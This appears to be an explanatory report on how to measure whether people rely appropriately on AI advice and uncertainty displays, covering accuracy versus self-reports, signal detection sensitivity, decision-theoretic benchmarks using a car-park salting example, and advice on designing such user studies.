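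Self-reports are easy to collect but can be badly misleading. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, out of 5, fell from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. A researcher who asked only about confidence would have concluded that the explanation helped and the answer did not, but accuracy improved only after the answer.

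Checking an answer is also only a step towards a good decision. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or look it up and still get it wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier studies by whether they examined scepticism, verification or reliance.

Accuracy is the most common objective measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It counts every mistake equally, so it is less suitable when some mistakes are much worse than others, as in medicine. Suppose two groups of doctors each make ten mistakes on 100 patients, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed cancer as a loss of 100. Both groups are 90% accurate, but a group that raises ten false alarms has a loss of 10, while one that raises nine and misses one cancer has a loss of 109.

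### Why lower agreement is not success

A display that makes people agree with the model less can seem to help, because people often follow wrong advice. Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right in 70 of 100 cases. Anyone who rejects one of its wrong answers then gets the right one.

| How users respond | Agree when model is right | Agree when model is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
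| No display | 80% | 80% | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| More doubt about everything | 60% | 60% | 42 + 12 = 54 |
| More doubt about wrong answers only | 80% | 40% | 56 + 18 = 74 |

General doubt leads to eight fewer correct decisions, while doubt about the model's wrong answers leads to twelve more. Only the last group gets more right than the 70 it would get by always following the model.

He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, found a similar pattern among 233 people who checked factual claims with an AI's help. Those who worked through each claim in the same steps as the AI relied on it less, which helped when its advice was misleading, but their decisions were no better overall.

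A display can make people doubt wrong answers only if its uncertainty estimates can identify those answers. Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people to judge whether an AI partner had picked the right puzzle piece. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong choices. The researchers then made the messages describe the piece precisely and hedge on choices they knew were wrong. People accepted only 36% of the wrong choices with these messages, and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But that knowledge isn't available in real use. The AI's own uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying its wrong choices, and hedges based on it could do more harm than good. A test of a display therefore has to use the estimates that the finished product will show.

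### Measures of appropriate reliance

The simplest measures are over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance, the share of right advice that they reject. The two scores described earlier also account for a person's first answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) explains that Schemmer and colleagues call them relative AI reliance (how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice) and relative self-reliance (how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice).

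Both scores use only a fraction of the data. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), each participant saw 30 problems, and one of the AIs was right 71% of the time, so it was wrong on about nine. If a participant's first answer was right on six of those nine, changing one final answer would move their relative self-reliance by 17 percentage points.

Asking people for a first answer may also change their behaviour, because it makes them think before they see the advice. A doctor with a prediction already on her screen may not stop to think first. The effect is not always large, however. An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the prediction immediately.

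People can rely on an AI almost perfectly and still make poor decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who label images with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can tell exactly when the AI is right and use its answer then, and otherwise they answer on their own. Avery is right on 80% of images without help and Blake on 50%, so their final accuracies are 82% and 55%.

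Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect things, offers a way to separate general caution from the ability to spot errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. If *H* is the share of wrong answers a person rejects and *F* is the share of right answers they reject, their sensitivity is

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

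where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the table above, sensitivity is 0 in the first two rows and about 1.1 in the third. The fall in agreement from 80% to 60% changed only how readily people rejected answers.

How readily people should reject a model's answers depends on how often the model is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. If the model is right 70% of the time and both mistakes are equally bad, a person should reject an answer only if the evidence is at least 2.3 times (70/30) as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to 0.23. So the appropriate rate of agreement with the model depends on the task.

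### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

All of these measures use the outcome to decide whether advice was right. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of two identical loan applications for which an AI predicts repayment. One applicant repays and the other defaults. By these measures, a lender who accepts both predictions has relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, although the lender had no way to tell the cases apart. The paper proposes judging the strategy instead, so that following the AI is appropriate when the AI is more likely to be right than the person, given what the person can know at the time.

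The problem is worse when the two kinds of error carry different losses. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who must decide each night whether to salt a car park. The loss is 100 if it freezes and there is no salt, and 10 if there is salt and it does not freeze. The forecast low always has a mean of 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally often.

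| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Expected loss without salt | Expected loss with salt | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.62% | 0.62 | 9.94 | No salt |
| 3°C | 4.78% | 4.78 | 9.52 | No salt |
| 4°C | 10.56% | 10.56 | 8.94 | Salt |
| 5°C | 15.87% | 15.87 | 8.41 | Salt |
| Average | 7.96% | 7.96 | 9.20 | |

Someone who takes the best action every night will put down salt on half of all nights, and on most of those it won't freeze. If a researcher scored each decision against the weather, this person would be right only 55% of the time. Someone who never used salt would be right 92% of the time but would have a higher average loss.

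### The most a display could be worth

The same example shows how to calculate what a display could achieve. An ideal user who sees only the average forecast has the same information every night. The best she can do is never use salt, for an expected loss of 7.96. If she can also see the spread, she salts on the two more uncertain kinds of night, and her expected loss is

(0.62 + 4.78 + 8.94 + 8.41) / 4 = 5.69.

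The difference, 2.27 per night, is the value of the information. No display of the spread could reduce the loss by more than this unless it also improved how people used what they already knew. Hullman and colleagues use the same calculation to compare ways of presenting a model's uncertainty.

Suppose a real manager sees the spread and salts on every night except the most certain kind. Her average loss is 6.87, which is 1.08 less than 7.96, so she gets about 48% of the possible benefit. A manager who becomes nervous and salts every night loses 9.20 and would have done better to ignore the forecast. If people's average loss is no lower than 7.96, the scores give no evidence that they learned anything from the display.

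To find out why the first manager fell short, a researcher could also ask her for the chance of freezing. If she answers 5% on the nights when it is 4.78% but still uses salt, she has read the display correctly and chosen badly. If she answers 15%, she has misread the display, and it needs improvement.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to people who have both their own initial answer and a model's advice. The ideal user follows whichever is more likely to be right in each case. The paper divides a real user's shortfall from this ideal into reliance loss, from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

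Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed, but found that this overreliance hurt people's performance only a little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped. In Lai and Tan's experiment on deception, even an ideal user would have done only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI, so the experiment could not have shown people and the AI together doing much better than the AI alone, whatever the display.

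When every case is different, researchers have too little data to know what an ideal user would conclude from each one, so they can only estimate upper and lower limits for the benchmark. The benchmark also has to include what people know beyond the display, because a manager who can see ice forming could make better decisions than an "ideal" user who has only the forecast.

### Planning the test

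A team should calculate the benchmark before it recruits anyone, because this can show that a test is bound to fail. In the salt example, suppose participants earn $1 per decision, less one cent for each point of loss. An ideal user would earn 94.3 cents by reading the spread and 92.0 cents by ignoring it, and few people would study a chart for an extra 2.3 cents.

**A test should include a control group that sees the same model's predictions without any uncertainty.** *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) did this by showing participants an AI's original probabilities, recalibrated probabilities, or only its predicted categories. It also based the chance of a bonus on participants' Brier scores, which gave them a reason to state their real beliefs. For a chatbot, another group could see the same number of hedges placed at random. If that group does as well as the one with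 real hedges, the hedges help by making people more cautious in general.

Participants need to know the possible actions, how the researchers will score them, and enough about the cases to work out the best choice. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions with AI and found that only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition. In the other 29, participants who seemed to decide poorly may have been responding reasonably to a vague question.

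**Test models should have realistic error rates.** Many experiments use a model that is wrong far more often than a real one would be. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), half the statements participants judged were lies, and one group had an AI that was right only 54% of the time. High error rates hide the harm done by general doubt. In the two-option example, the fall in agreement from 80% to 60% would not change the number of correct decisions if the model were right half the time, but would lead to 16 fewer if it were right on 90 of 100 cases.

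**A test needs enough model errors.** This conflicts with realism, because a good model makes few mistakes. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) gave people eight trials with each display, and the AI made its worst suggestion in only one of the eight. A study needs roughly 170 responses to wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in how often people accept those answers. It needs more if each person contributes several, because one person's responses tend to be alike. If the model is wrong on 5% of cases and each person sees 40 cases, each person sees about two wrong answers, so each group needs at least 85 people. A team could include extra errors and then weight the results to match the real error rate. But people may become warier when they see many mistakes, so the team should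 confirm the result in a smaller trial at the normal rate.

**The answer key is worth checking**, because faulty labels can make sensible people look gullible. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), over-reliance was 15.6% when measured against the original labels for 50 medical images. It was 7.8% when the study used an independent radiologist's judgements instead and excluded ambiguous images, which left 27. Some of the drop may come from losing the hard cases.

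**Tests should involve the people who will use the display, with something at stake.** In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) took a more realistic approach in *AI, Take the Wheel*, running trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI partners. Teams gave an answer before they saw the AI's suggestions, and could silence a partner that kept losing them points. Eight of the nine teams gained from silencing partners, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The share of wrong answers in the rounds with AI suggestions fell from 28% to 18% as the teams gained experience, an improvement that a short test would have missed.

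**A display needs retesting when the model changes.** Suppose an update makes the model in the earlier table right on 95 of 100 cases, but people keep relying on it as they did before. Those with the better display agree with 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and get 79 cases right. Those without it get 77, so the display's advantage has shrunk from twelve correct decisions to two. Both groups would get 95 right by always following the model. An update can also make the model's estimates less well calibrated, which the team can check without recruiting participants. It is harder to predict whether people will adjust to the new model, since Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance changes when a system's performance changes.
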